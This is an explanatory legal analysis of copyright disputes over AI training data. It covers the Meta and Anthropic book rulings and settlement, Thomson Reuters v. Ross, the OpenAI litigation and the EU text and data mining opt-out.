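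In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that Meta first tried to buy licences for books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But authors, not publishers, generally hold the right to license books for AI training, and only one publisher offered Meta a price. Meta had already downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether books improved its models. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on those copies. After staff confirmed that LibGen held most of the books the publishers could have licensed, Meta dropped the negotiations.

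### How Anthropic bought and scanned printed books

Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to a passage Judge Alsup quoted. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business slog as possible. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another large technology company soon made a deal with a major publisher.

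Turvey's team turned to book distributors and retailers instead. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them into searchable PDF files, and threw the paper away. Anthropic catalogued the scans and added them to the same central library as the pirated files, which it also kept. It planned to "store everything forever". Hundreds of engineers had access to the collection. They picked out sets of books for each model and tested which mixtures worked best. The scans included all the books that the three authors were suing over, and the pirated files included most of them.

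### Three acts, judged separately

Anthropic argued that it had used the books only for training, and that this purpose excused every copy made along the way. Alsup disagreed and, following the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, considered the use of each set of copies separately. He reached a different conclusion about the pirated library than about the rest.

Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative". He reasoned that people have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them in their own writing without paying again each time. He assumed in the authors' favour that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word, and that the company had chosen the books for the quality of their prose. Neither point changed the result, because software between the model and the user blocked infringing output and the authors had not alleged that any got through. Alsup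 wrote that it would be a different case if infringing output had reached users. Six weeks earlier, the Copyright Office had rejected the same comparison with human readers and had taken memorisation more seriously.

The authors' stronger argument was that Anthropic did not need their particular books, because it could have paid staff writers to produce good examples or spent more on computing. Alsup accepted this as fact but held that copying has to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. He reasoned that a model needs so much text that using any one book is about as reasonable as using another.

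Alsup also allowed the scanning, but for a narrower reason than Anthropic had offered. Anthropic said that scanning was fair because it served training. Alsup held that it was fair because the company had paid for each copy, destroyed the paper, and kept one internal digital copy in its place. The authors objected that they could have charged more for digital copies. He assumed so, but held that copyright does not entitle an author to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. This reasoning would cover a company that bought books and replaced them with scans but never trained on them, though not one that scanned borrowed books and returned them, because that would create an extra copy.

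Alsup found that all four fair use factors counted against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so he treated building a permanent, general-purpose library as a separate use, one that replaced purchases copy for copy. In a passage not necessary to his decision, he also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. He ordered a trial on the library and the damages. He wrote that Anthropic's later purchases of the same titles would not cancel its liability but might reduce the damages.

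### Why Meta won

Chhabria also thought that training was highly transformative, but he judged Meta's downloads together with the training. In his view, calling the downloads "piracy" assumed the answer, since fair use determines whether a copy was unlawful. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write about shadow libraries, which would almost certainly be fair use. Chhabria saw no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for anything except training, which explains part of his difference from Alsup. But the two judges seem to disagree about a company that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it.

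He did not clear Meta's use of shadow libraries altogether. The downloads would have counted against Meta if they had helped keep the libraries running, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this. The claim that Meta had distributed their books while torrenting them was still pending, because neither side had asked him to rule on it.

Because the purpose of the copying strongly favoured Meta, the authors needed a decisive win on market harm. Chhabria saw three ways to get one. The first was to show that Llama, Meta's model, reproduced their books, but neither side's expert could make it produce more than 50 words of any of them, even with prompts designed to extract them. The second was to claim the licence fees that Meta had not paid. Chhabria rejected this as circular, and Alsup had already held that copyright does not entitle authors to a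 market in training licences.

The remaining way to show market harm was market dilution, which the authors had hardly argued and had not mentioned in their complaint or their own motion for judgment. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. In reply, the authors pointed to a few paragraphs in an expert report about AI-written books on Amazon. Chhabria asked whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with a comic memoir by Sarah Silverman or a study of domestic violence, how many sales they took, and how much greater the harm was than if Meta had not copied the authors' books. The authors had no evidence on any of these questions. He gave judgment to Meta, adding that the ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments".

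### The case for market dilution

Chhabria nevertheless devoted much of his opinion to the argument he thought they should have made. Copyright exists to give people a reason to create, so under the fourth factor courts consider whether the copying takes sales from the original. Training a model on a book can do this even if the model never reproduces the book. If a reader buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person, the human author loses a sale. A single imitator does little damage, so earlier judges seldom had to consider the problem. But a language model can generate millions of competing works in a tiny fraction of the time people would need, and it writes better ones because its developer trained it on human books. The copying therefore undermines the market for the books copied. Chhabria expected that authors with better evidence would often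 win.

Judge Chhabria did not expect AI-generated works to harm all authors equally. People who want Agatha Christie will keep buying her books, but AI-written mysteries might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought news and gardening manuals were more vulnerable than literary novels, since readers care less about who wrote them. As a result, well-known authors, who can best afford to sue, have the weakest claims. The thirteen authors who sued Meta included two Pulitzer Prize winners.

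Alsup had already given the strongest reply. He assumed that AI would cause an explosion of competing works, and said the authors might as well complain about schoolchildren being taught to write well. The Copyright Act, he wrote, does not "protect authors against competition". Nobody owns a genre, so a new romance that copies nobody's words takes nothing legally protected from other romance novelists. Matthew Sag made a similar argument in a 2024 law review article that Chhabria discussed, and the Justice Department has since taken the same side.

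Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless books. This does not fully answer Alsup, since it is hard to see why a million new detective novels should be infringement if a thousand are lawful competition. Chhabria's argument about where the model's ability comes from is stronger. Meta had relied on cases in which video game companies copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible games. He pointed out that those companies did not profit from the creative expression in the code, whereas a language model learns from the creative expression in the works it is trained on.

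The two judges agreed that the competing AI-generated books do not infringe. The authors were suing over the copies made for training, which do infringe unless fair use excuses them, and Chhabria was asking what would happen to authors if it did. The dispute is over whether a lost sale counts under the fourth factor only when the reader gets some of the author's own expression instead. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that the only harm that matters is market substitution, and each side can read that phrase to support its view of a machine-written romance novel.

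Even if the market dilution theory is right, it will be hard to prove. Chhabria accepted that the market should be compared with one in which developers train models only on other text, such as books out of copyright. He presumed that those models would be much worse at writing, but nobody had tested this. If they were nearly as good, most of the competing AI-generated works would have appeared anyway, and an author whose livelihood was destroyed by AI could still lose the case.

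Chhabria's ruling does not bind other courts, or even other judges of his own court, just as Alsup's did not bind him. His remarks on dilution were also unnecessary to the result, since Meta won. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) therefore describes them as dicta, comments that do not form part of a decision. Another judge may still find them convincing. So far the dilution theory's main official support is the Copyright Office report, which predates the ruling by more than six weeks.

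### How a class action turned six books into half a million

Alsup's piracy ruling alone exposed Anthropic to at most $900,000 in statutory damages, because the three authors had a total of six books among the pirated files and the maximum award was $150,000 per work.

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other owners of rights to books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. Copyright claims are difficult to group because somebody has to establish who owns each work. This was easier here because Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs along with the files, and the lawyers could match those catalogues to the Copyright Office's records. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered them in the United States in time to claim statutory damages. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced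 more than seven million files to 482,460 works.

| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,000 (approximate settlement) | $1.45 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic had reason to fear the award in the bottom row of the table, since Alsup had found that Mann knew the LibGen books were pirated. The trial was due in December 2025, according to *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*, an explainer by the New York law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The largest possible jury award was more than seventy times the "one billion dollars in annual revenue" that Alsup had mentioned in June.

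The authors also faced risks. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to review the class certification, and both sides had finished their written arguments. If Anthropic had won, the case would have covered only six books. Courts have also suggested that multibillion-dollar statutory awards to a large class may violate the constitutional right to due process. The two sides signed an outline settlement in August 2025. The price per work was about four times the ordinary statutory minimum and about 2% of the maximum.

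### What the settlement covers

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, plus $3,000 for each work above 500,000 on the list of covered works, but the list did not exceed that number. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) divides the money into two payments of $300 million and two of $450 million. The last payment is due within two years of the judge's preliminary approval in September 2025, or sooner if Anthropic raises enough capital. Authors and publishers share the payment for each book according to their contracts, or by a default split.

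| What class members gave up, for listed books | What they kept |
|---|---|
| Claims over downloading and sharing by torrent | Claims over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025 |
| Claims over scanning | Claims over infringing output, past or future |
| Claims over keeping copies in the library | Claims over books that are not on the list |
| Claims over training and developing models | Claims against other companies |

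The settlement did not give Anthropic a licence to use any book in future. Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated files and everything copied from them within 30 days of final judgment, unless it was legally required to preserve them. It may keep its scans of print books, even of the same titles.

Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on portions of both. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. The agreement contains no such statement about Books3.

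Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the listed works and validly withdrawn only 1,802. Some objectors said $1.5 billion was too little. Others wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books. She overruled them all, noting that the authors could have lost at trial and that the non-monetary demands went beyond what the settlement could provide. The class's lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, almost seven times the value of their time. She called that a windfall and based their fee on the hours worked.

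Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that several people had appealed against the approval of the settlement. Anthropic must keep paying into the fund during the appeals, but the administrator cannot pay authors until the appeals have ended and left the judgment in place.

### A price without a precedent

By settling, the authors gave up the chance to appeal Alsup's ruling on training, and Anthropic gave up the chance to appeal his ruling on the pirated library. The objectors' appeals concern whether the settlement is fair to the class, so they are unlikely to produce a decision on fair use. Other judges can cite Alsup's order on all three acts, but only as the opinion of one trial judge.

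The settlement suited Anthropic well, as the company kept a favourable ruling on training and avoided the risk that the Ninth Circuit would uphold an unfavourable one on piracy. The release also covers the scanning and training claims that Anthropic had already won, so class members cannot revive them for the listed books. The authors got a large payment without having to win on appeal.

Lawyers in later cases can start from the settlement's figure of $3,000 per book, but that was compensation for pirating registered books, not a licence fee. It also reflects peculiarities of American law, above all statutory damages and class actions. Spread over all seven million files, the settlement comes to a little over $200 each. Owners of unregistered books got nothing. They can still sue, but without statutory damages few would find it worthwhile to prove an actual loss on one book.

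### Did developers stop using unlicensed books?

Anthropic's settlement cost it about $3,000 per pirated book, while a used paperback costs a few dollars, so a developer that follows Alsup's order has a strong financial incentive to buy the paperback and scan it. The author earns nothing from a second-hand sale. Anthropic hired Turvey six months before the authors sued, which suggests that legal risk had already pushed it away from shadow libraries. But it moved to buying paper books and let the licensing talks lapse.

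Plaintiffs have responded by focusing on how developers obtained their data. In September 2025 two novelists sued Apple, alleging that it had trained on Books3. That December the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued six AI companies over books from shadow libraries. They did not seek to represent a class because they thought the Anthropic settlement was a bargain for the company and wanted the higher statutory awards. In January 2026 music publishers already suing Anthropic over song lyrics filed a second case, claiming more than $3 billion for songbooks and sheet music they said the company had torrented. They had learned of the downloads from the *Bartz* litigation.

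The best evidence that rightsholders can discourage unlicensed training itself also comes from the music industry. Record labels had sued two song generators, Udio and Suno, for training on their recordings without permission. In autumn 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both, on terms that included licences for new models. Udio and Suno were in a weaker legal position than Anthropic, because they sell songs to people who might otherwise listen to the recordings. That would have made fair use harder to argue on both the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market. Universal had also accused Suno of ripping recordings from YouTube, so how Suno acquired its data may have mattered too.

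For books, then, the deterrent applies mainly to piracy, which is hard for outsiders to confirm. The public learned about Anthropic's library only because a court made the company hand over documents. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing which books had gone into which models, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled.

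## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the OpenAI litigation

The first American appeal court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that had shut down five years earlier. Ross's system did not generate text, and the judges stressed that they were not deciding a case about generative AI. But the ruling came while OpenAI and Microsoft were asking Judge Stein in New York to rule that their own training was fair use, and by the end of October lawyers were citing it to him.

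### A search engine trained on headnotes

Nobody owns the text of American judicial opinions, but Thomson Reuters makes money by organising and annotating them on Westlaw, a subscription database for lawyers. Above each opinion, Westlaw shows headnotes, which are short statements of its points of law, each linked to the relevant passage. According to the appeal court's opinion, written by Montgomery-Reeves, Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language. A headnote must also make sense to someone who has not read the case.

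Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer. A lawyer typed a question in ordinary English, and the system picked out passages from about ten million judicial opinions. The system needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions. Thomson Reuters says it had refused Ross a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's summary of the appeal, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

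Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They often took the question from a Westlaw headnote because that was easy. For example, they might turn a headnote stating that a landlord must repair a common staircase into "Must a landlord repair a common staircase?" The passage graded great was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its system on the memos but did not show headnotes to its customers.

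Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but continued to defend itself.

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge in Delaware, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide whether the copying was fair use. He later postponed the trial, and in February 2025 he decided the question himself in favour of Thomson Reuters. A losing party usually cannot appeal until the whole case is over, but Bibas allowed an early appeal because he thought both main questions were "hard under existing precedent", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) reported.

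### Why copyright protects the headnotes

Copyright protects only original work, meaning work the author created independently and with at least a little creativity. Ross argued that a headnote that briefly paraphrases a judge's decision does not qualify. The court disagreed because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, an editor still had to choose which points of law mattered and how to state them, although nobody owns the opinions themselves. The court left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly, because none of the headnotes in the appeal did.

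Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the questions in the memos but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the three texts for each one and concluded that, for 2,243 of them, no reasonable juror could doubt that the memo writers had copied the headnote. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that the writers had copied these headnotes, or that it was responsible for its contractor's copying.

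Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, because the owner of the wording would control the idea. The objection has some force for a one-sentence rule of law, which a careful lawyer has little freedom in wording. But in each of the 2,243 cases, the judge had already stated the point in noticeably different words, so the editor's wording was not the only one available.

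### How each fair use factor came out

Ross did worse on appeal than it had before Bibas, because it lost a factor that he had given it.

| Factor | Judge Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount used | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

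Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only to train a machine. The court said this was "arguably" a slight difference, but found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that does the same.

The court explained why two lines of earlier cases did not help Ross. In *Google Books*, the copying produced a search tool that did not replace reading the books and could lead people to buy them, but Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. The software cases, including *Google v. Oracle*, allowed programmers to copy code they needed to make programs work together. Ross did not need the headnotes, because its contractor could have written questions from the opinions themselves, and the court wrote that "ease is not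 a justification for copying".

Ross had also tried to get into Westlaw directly, using an investor's login after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo lawyer to ask about an account. The court was unsure how much good faith still matters in fair use, but held that to the extent it does, Ross's conduct counted against the company.

The second factor slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. The two courts differed most clearly on the third. Bibas had decided it for Ross because no headnote reached its customers, the same approach the *Google Books* judges took. The Third Circuit asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, since the opinions were free and the purpose was not transformative. Ross said it had used only about 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be roughly 22,000,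 ten times as many as the ruling covers. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work. This test is harder for developers, because a model does not pass automatically if it never reveals its training text.

The court gave market harm to Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market.

Ross also appealed to the public interest, arguing that its copying would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would stall AI development. In March 2026 it told the judges that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). That argument was weak coming from Ross, a defunct company that had helped law firms find cases. In September it pointed the judges to the Justice Department's brief in the OpenAI litigation, and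 Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support Ross. None of this changed the result.

### Is an unpaid licence fee a harm?

Besides harm to the market for legal research platforms, Bibas had counted harm to what he thought was an obvious potential market in "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). It did not matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had entered that market. Ross had the burden of showing that its copying would not harm such a market, and it had not done so.

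Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, called it circular to count lost licensing fees against fair use. LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026) reports that he told the judges nobody bought headnotes as training material, and that any copyright owner could claim it would have licensed the very use in dispute. A critic who quotes a novel in a review pays nothing, because quotation for criticism is usually fair use. If the novelist could count the unpaid quotation fee as a loss, the loss would weigh against fair use, and without fair use the critic would owe the fee. The same reasoning would count against everyone who relies on fair use, because they have all avoided paying.

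Fifteen law professors disagreed, arguing in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) that Bibas's analysis was not circular and that Ross had harmed a real licensing market. The usual reply to the circularity objection comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision of the Second Circuit, the appeal court for New York. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files, although publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The judges agreed that counting every possible fee would be circular, so they counted only fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under this test, a critic owes nothing for quoting a book in a review, because there has never been a market for such quotations, but a company that ignores an established licence may lose.

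Whether AI training passes the *Texaco* test depends on what the existing licensing deals show. The Copyright Alliance listed several for Judge Stein, including OpenAI's agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer and The New York Times's agreement with Amazon. These are awkward for the defence because OpenAI, a defendant, has bought content and the Times, a plaintiff, has sold it.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, answers that a developer may pay for a licence for reasons other than permission to train, such as to get access to material it could not otherwise get, or to settle or avoid a lawsuit. Most of the deals date from after the first lawsuits, so it is hard to tell what a developer would have paid without the threat of being sued. Sag also thinks licensing is impossible at the scale of the internet.

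Second Circuit law offers another way to avoid the circularity: courts can settle the purpose of the copying first. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), about a searchable library of scanned books, the Second Circuit held that lost licence fees count only when the new use substitutes for the original. In a 2006 case about concert posters reprinted in a history of the Grateful Dead, it held that an owner cannot claim a lost fee for a transformative use. These decisions bind Judge Stein, as *Texaco* does. If he finds that training is transformative, the unpaid fees will probably not matter, however many licensing deals the publishers can cite. If he finds that it is not, OpenAI will already be losing, and the fees will strengthen the case against it.

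The harm before the Third Circuit was simpler. A law firm that left Westlaw for Ross was a lost customer whether or not anyone sells training data, so the circularity objection does not apply to that part of the reasoning. When Montgomery-Reeves summarised why the use was unfair, she cited Ross's competition with Westlaw and its similar purpose, and did not mention a licensing market. A licensing market would have been an odd basis for the ruling anyway, since Thomson Reuters had refused to deal with Ross and was using headnotes to train its own search tool, WestSearch Plus.

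### Who took sides

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* counts ten amicus briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters. Its author joined one of the briefs for Ross.

Ross's supporters had different reasons for wanting the court to reverse Bibas. Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of companies in Ross's line of business, argued that headnotes are not copyrightable at all. A win on that point would have helped them compete with Westlaw without relying on fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed with library associations and the Internet Archive. Copyright professors, Authors Alliance and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also backed Ross.

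Three technology trade bodies, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, filed a joint brief supporting Ross. CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, but no frontier developer filed under its own name. The facts of the case were bad for the industry because Ross had copied from a direct competitor that had refused it a license. A large developer might have settled, but Ross had no product left to protect and little reason to consider how a loss would affect other companies.

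Disney, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros. signed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters in their own names. The trade associations for record labels, music publishers, book publishers and newspapers also supported Thomson Reuters, as did standards bodies that sell technical codes. So did RELX, which owns LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival. RELX also sells annotated case law, so a ruling that headnotes are free to copy would have hurt both companies.

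### How far the ruling reaches

Before the decision, Davies opened his argument for Ross by saying that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* (Hughes, 2025) reports that Thomson Reuters had said the dispute differed from others about AI training. The judges agreed with Thomson Reuters and called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". After Thomson Reuters won, its supporters took a broader view of the case, as in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which had filed a brief supporting the company.

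Some news coverage went well beyond the decision. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court did not hold this, and such a rule would make almost any unlicensed training illegal. The headline of TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) is closer to the ruling but omits the most important fact, that Ross was trying to replace the product it had copied.

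The holding covers a company that unnecessarily copied a rival's protected text to train a non-generative system that did the same job as the rival's product. It binds federal trial courts in the Third Circuit but not those in New York or California, where most of the large AI cases are. It could still attract new cases to the circuit, because many American companies are incorporated in Delaware and a rightsholder can generally sue them there even if their offices are in San Francisco.

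The judgment covers only part of the dispute, so the rest, including damages, can return to the trial court. Ross would ordinarily have until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The court's method may matter more than its holding. The Justice Department had urged Judge Stein to assess training separately from anything the model does afterwards. The Third Circuit did nearly the opposite and judged Ross's training by the product that resulted, becoming the first appeals court to do so in an AI case. But Ross's system had only one use, so its training was closely tied to its product. A general chatbot translates letters, debugs software and explains the news, so a judge who follows the same method still has to decide which of those purposes to compare with the purpose of a newspaper article.

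### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft

Judge Stein is handling lawsuits by newspapers, online publishers and book authors against OpenAI. Many are also against Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and built its models into products such as Bing. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges moved the California cases to New York, where the others were already pending, so that one judge could deal with the evidence and the main motions.

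The plaintiffs object to more than training. The New York Times, which sued in December 2023, makes several claims:

- **Training.** OpenAI and Microsoft copied millions of Times articles to build their models.
- **Reproduction.** The models repeat articles nearly word for word. The Times attached 100 examples to its complaint. OpenAI replied that the paper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that normal users would not write.
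- **Search.** Chatbots that retrieve current articles give summaries detailed enough to replace them.
- **Users' copying.** The companies are also responsible when their users obtain infringing text.

The authors, who include George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, add that OpenAI took their books from shadow libraries. In October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss their claims about ChatGPT's output, finding that a jury could consider its summaries of Martin's novels similar enough to infringe. He had let most of the newspapers' main claims go ahead in April 2025 but dismissed some about the removal of copyright notices. In January 2026 he upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those logs should be a better guide than either side's test prompts to how often ordinary users receive copied text.

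Motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute, were due on 4 September 2026. The Copyright Alliance, which supported the plaintiffs' opposition, quoted the defendants as arguing that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases. The Alliance countered that fair use depends on the facts of each case, that the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision had undermined many of the defendants' precedents, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against the defendants.

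Each of the three AI rulings offers something to both sides.

| Ruling | For OpenAI and Microsoft | For the publishers and authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Training on books was highly transformative | Keeping a pirated library was unfair; infringing output would have made a different case |
| *Kadrey* | Training was fair, and the downloads were part of it | Authors with good evidence of market dilution could often win |
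| *Ross* | It concerned a direct competitor and no generative AI | Training for a competing product is barely transformative; ease does not justify copying |

The Alliance told Judge Stein that the defendants were wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It cited the Third Circuit's ruling only in its argument about transformative use, not in its section on licensing markets. The Alliance wants courts to recognise those markets, so it would surely have cited the ruling there if the ruling had settled the point.

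Sag's proposed brief, dated 29 October, supports neither party, though most of it would help OpenAI. He relies on both California rulings for the view that training is highly transformative, and he would judge a model by what it produces "under realistic conditions", which would give less weight to the newspaper's 100 examples. Unlike *Bartz*, he would consider the pirated source of books only when assessing market harm, not as a separate use. This could save OpenAI a great deal of money, since it might otherwise win on training and still owe damages for any books it pirated. Sag cites the Third Circuit once, when discussing whether lawful access matters, with Ross's misuse of other people's logins as an example.

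*Ross* probably helps the newspapers more than the novelists. A chatbot that finds and summarises this morning's report on interest rates does much the same job as the report, but it competes less clearly with a novel from 1996. Even for the newspapers, the comparison with *Ross* applies better to the chatbot's search feature than to its training, because the training data predates this morning's news.

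The two sides can also argue over whether OpenAI needed to copy the text. Ross had ten million free judicial opinions that would have served it just as well. OpenAI can argue that no free collection of text is large and varied enough to replace everything it copied. The publishers can answer that OpenAI could have paid for some of the text, as it did for Axel Springer's.

Judge Stein had not decided the motions by early November 2026. The losing side can appeal his decision to the Second Circuit, which decided *Google Books*, *HathiTrust* and *Texaco*. If that court judged training separately from the product, it would disagree with the Third Circuit, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts.

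## The EU opt-out rule and the AI Act

American courts are still deciding whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted works, but the European Union adopted a statutory rule in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Under that rule, anyone may copy works to mine them for patterns if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The AI Act of 2024 required companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to respect opt-outs, wherever they trained the models. Since then, developers and rightsholders have argued mostly about what counts as a valid opt-out and whether developers should also pay rightsholders who never opted out.

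### Who may mine, and for what

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) requires member states to include two exceptions for text and data mining in their own laws.

Article 3 allows universities, research institutes, libraries, museums and archives to copy any work they can lawfully access, if the copying is for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out or forbid this copying by contract. A company may fund a research institute, but an institute does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

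Article 4 covers everyone else and allows mining for any purpose, "regardless of any underlying commercial motive", as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* puts it. The miner must have lawful access to the works, may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and may not mine works whose rightsholders have expressly reserved their rights. According to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), rightsholders should make this reservation for works on the open web by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions.

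*The Big Sleep* is under copyright in the EU until the end of 2029. A Dutch university that has bought the e-book may copy it for research, even if the publisher objects. A chatbot company in Paris with the same e-book may mine it under Article 4 without paying a fee, unless the publisher has reserved its rights, in which case the company needs a licence.

### How companies got a commercial exception

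The Commission's 2016 proposal for a mining exception covered only research organisations. Scientific publishers had been resisting any exception since at least 2013, when they offered to license mining to researchers instead. Technology companies and universities wanted the exception to cover more people, and in September 2017 they wrote jointly to the Parliament's legal affairs committee, in a letter published by Science Europe (2017), an association of research bodies.

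Article 4 began as a much narrower exception, which a 2017 paper by the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, described as optional for member states. It covered only temporary copies, and only where rightsholders had not reserved their rights. The legal scholars Margoni and Kretschmer trace the provision to a Dutch proposal made late in the process, and note that the text and data mining articles drew far less attention than other parts of the directive.

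In April 2018 an open letter published by the European Alliance for Research Excellence (2018) called for a broader text and data mining exception that would allow "a high-quality, thriving AI industry in Europe". The signatories included a Finnish university, library groups, and the trade bodies CCIA, BSA, Bitkom, DIGITALEUROPE and EDiMA, whose members included Google and Facebook. In June the Alliance said that the draft at the time would "do more harm than good", according to CREATe's *EARE express disappointment in TDM reform* (2018).

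That September the Parliament backed a second exception open to anyone, but member states could leave it out and rightsholders could override it, according to IFLA's *The European Parliament’s position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018). Companies, startups and libraries then asked for a mandatory version in DigitalEurope's *Open letter* (2018), and asked again in January 2019. The Council of the EU (2019) still listed the question as open that month. In the final directive, the exception is mandatory and covers more than temporary copies.

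The companies had asked first, and the text moved towards their position in stages, but they did not get the opt-out removed. It is hard to say how much they influenced the changes, because universities and libraries had asked for much the same thing and a national government had proposed the first version.

These letters matter to a current dispute over whether Article 4 covers generative AI. Many rightsholders say it should not, because lawmakers in 2019 were not thinking of the technology. Lawmakers had certainly heard from the AI industry, although no one was then selling a model that could write a novel. When Germany put Article 4 into its own law, the government's explanatory memorandum described mining as especially important for machine learning, according to the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*.

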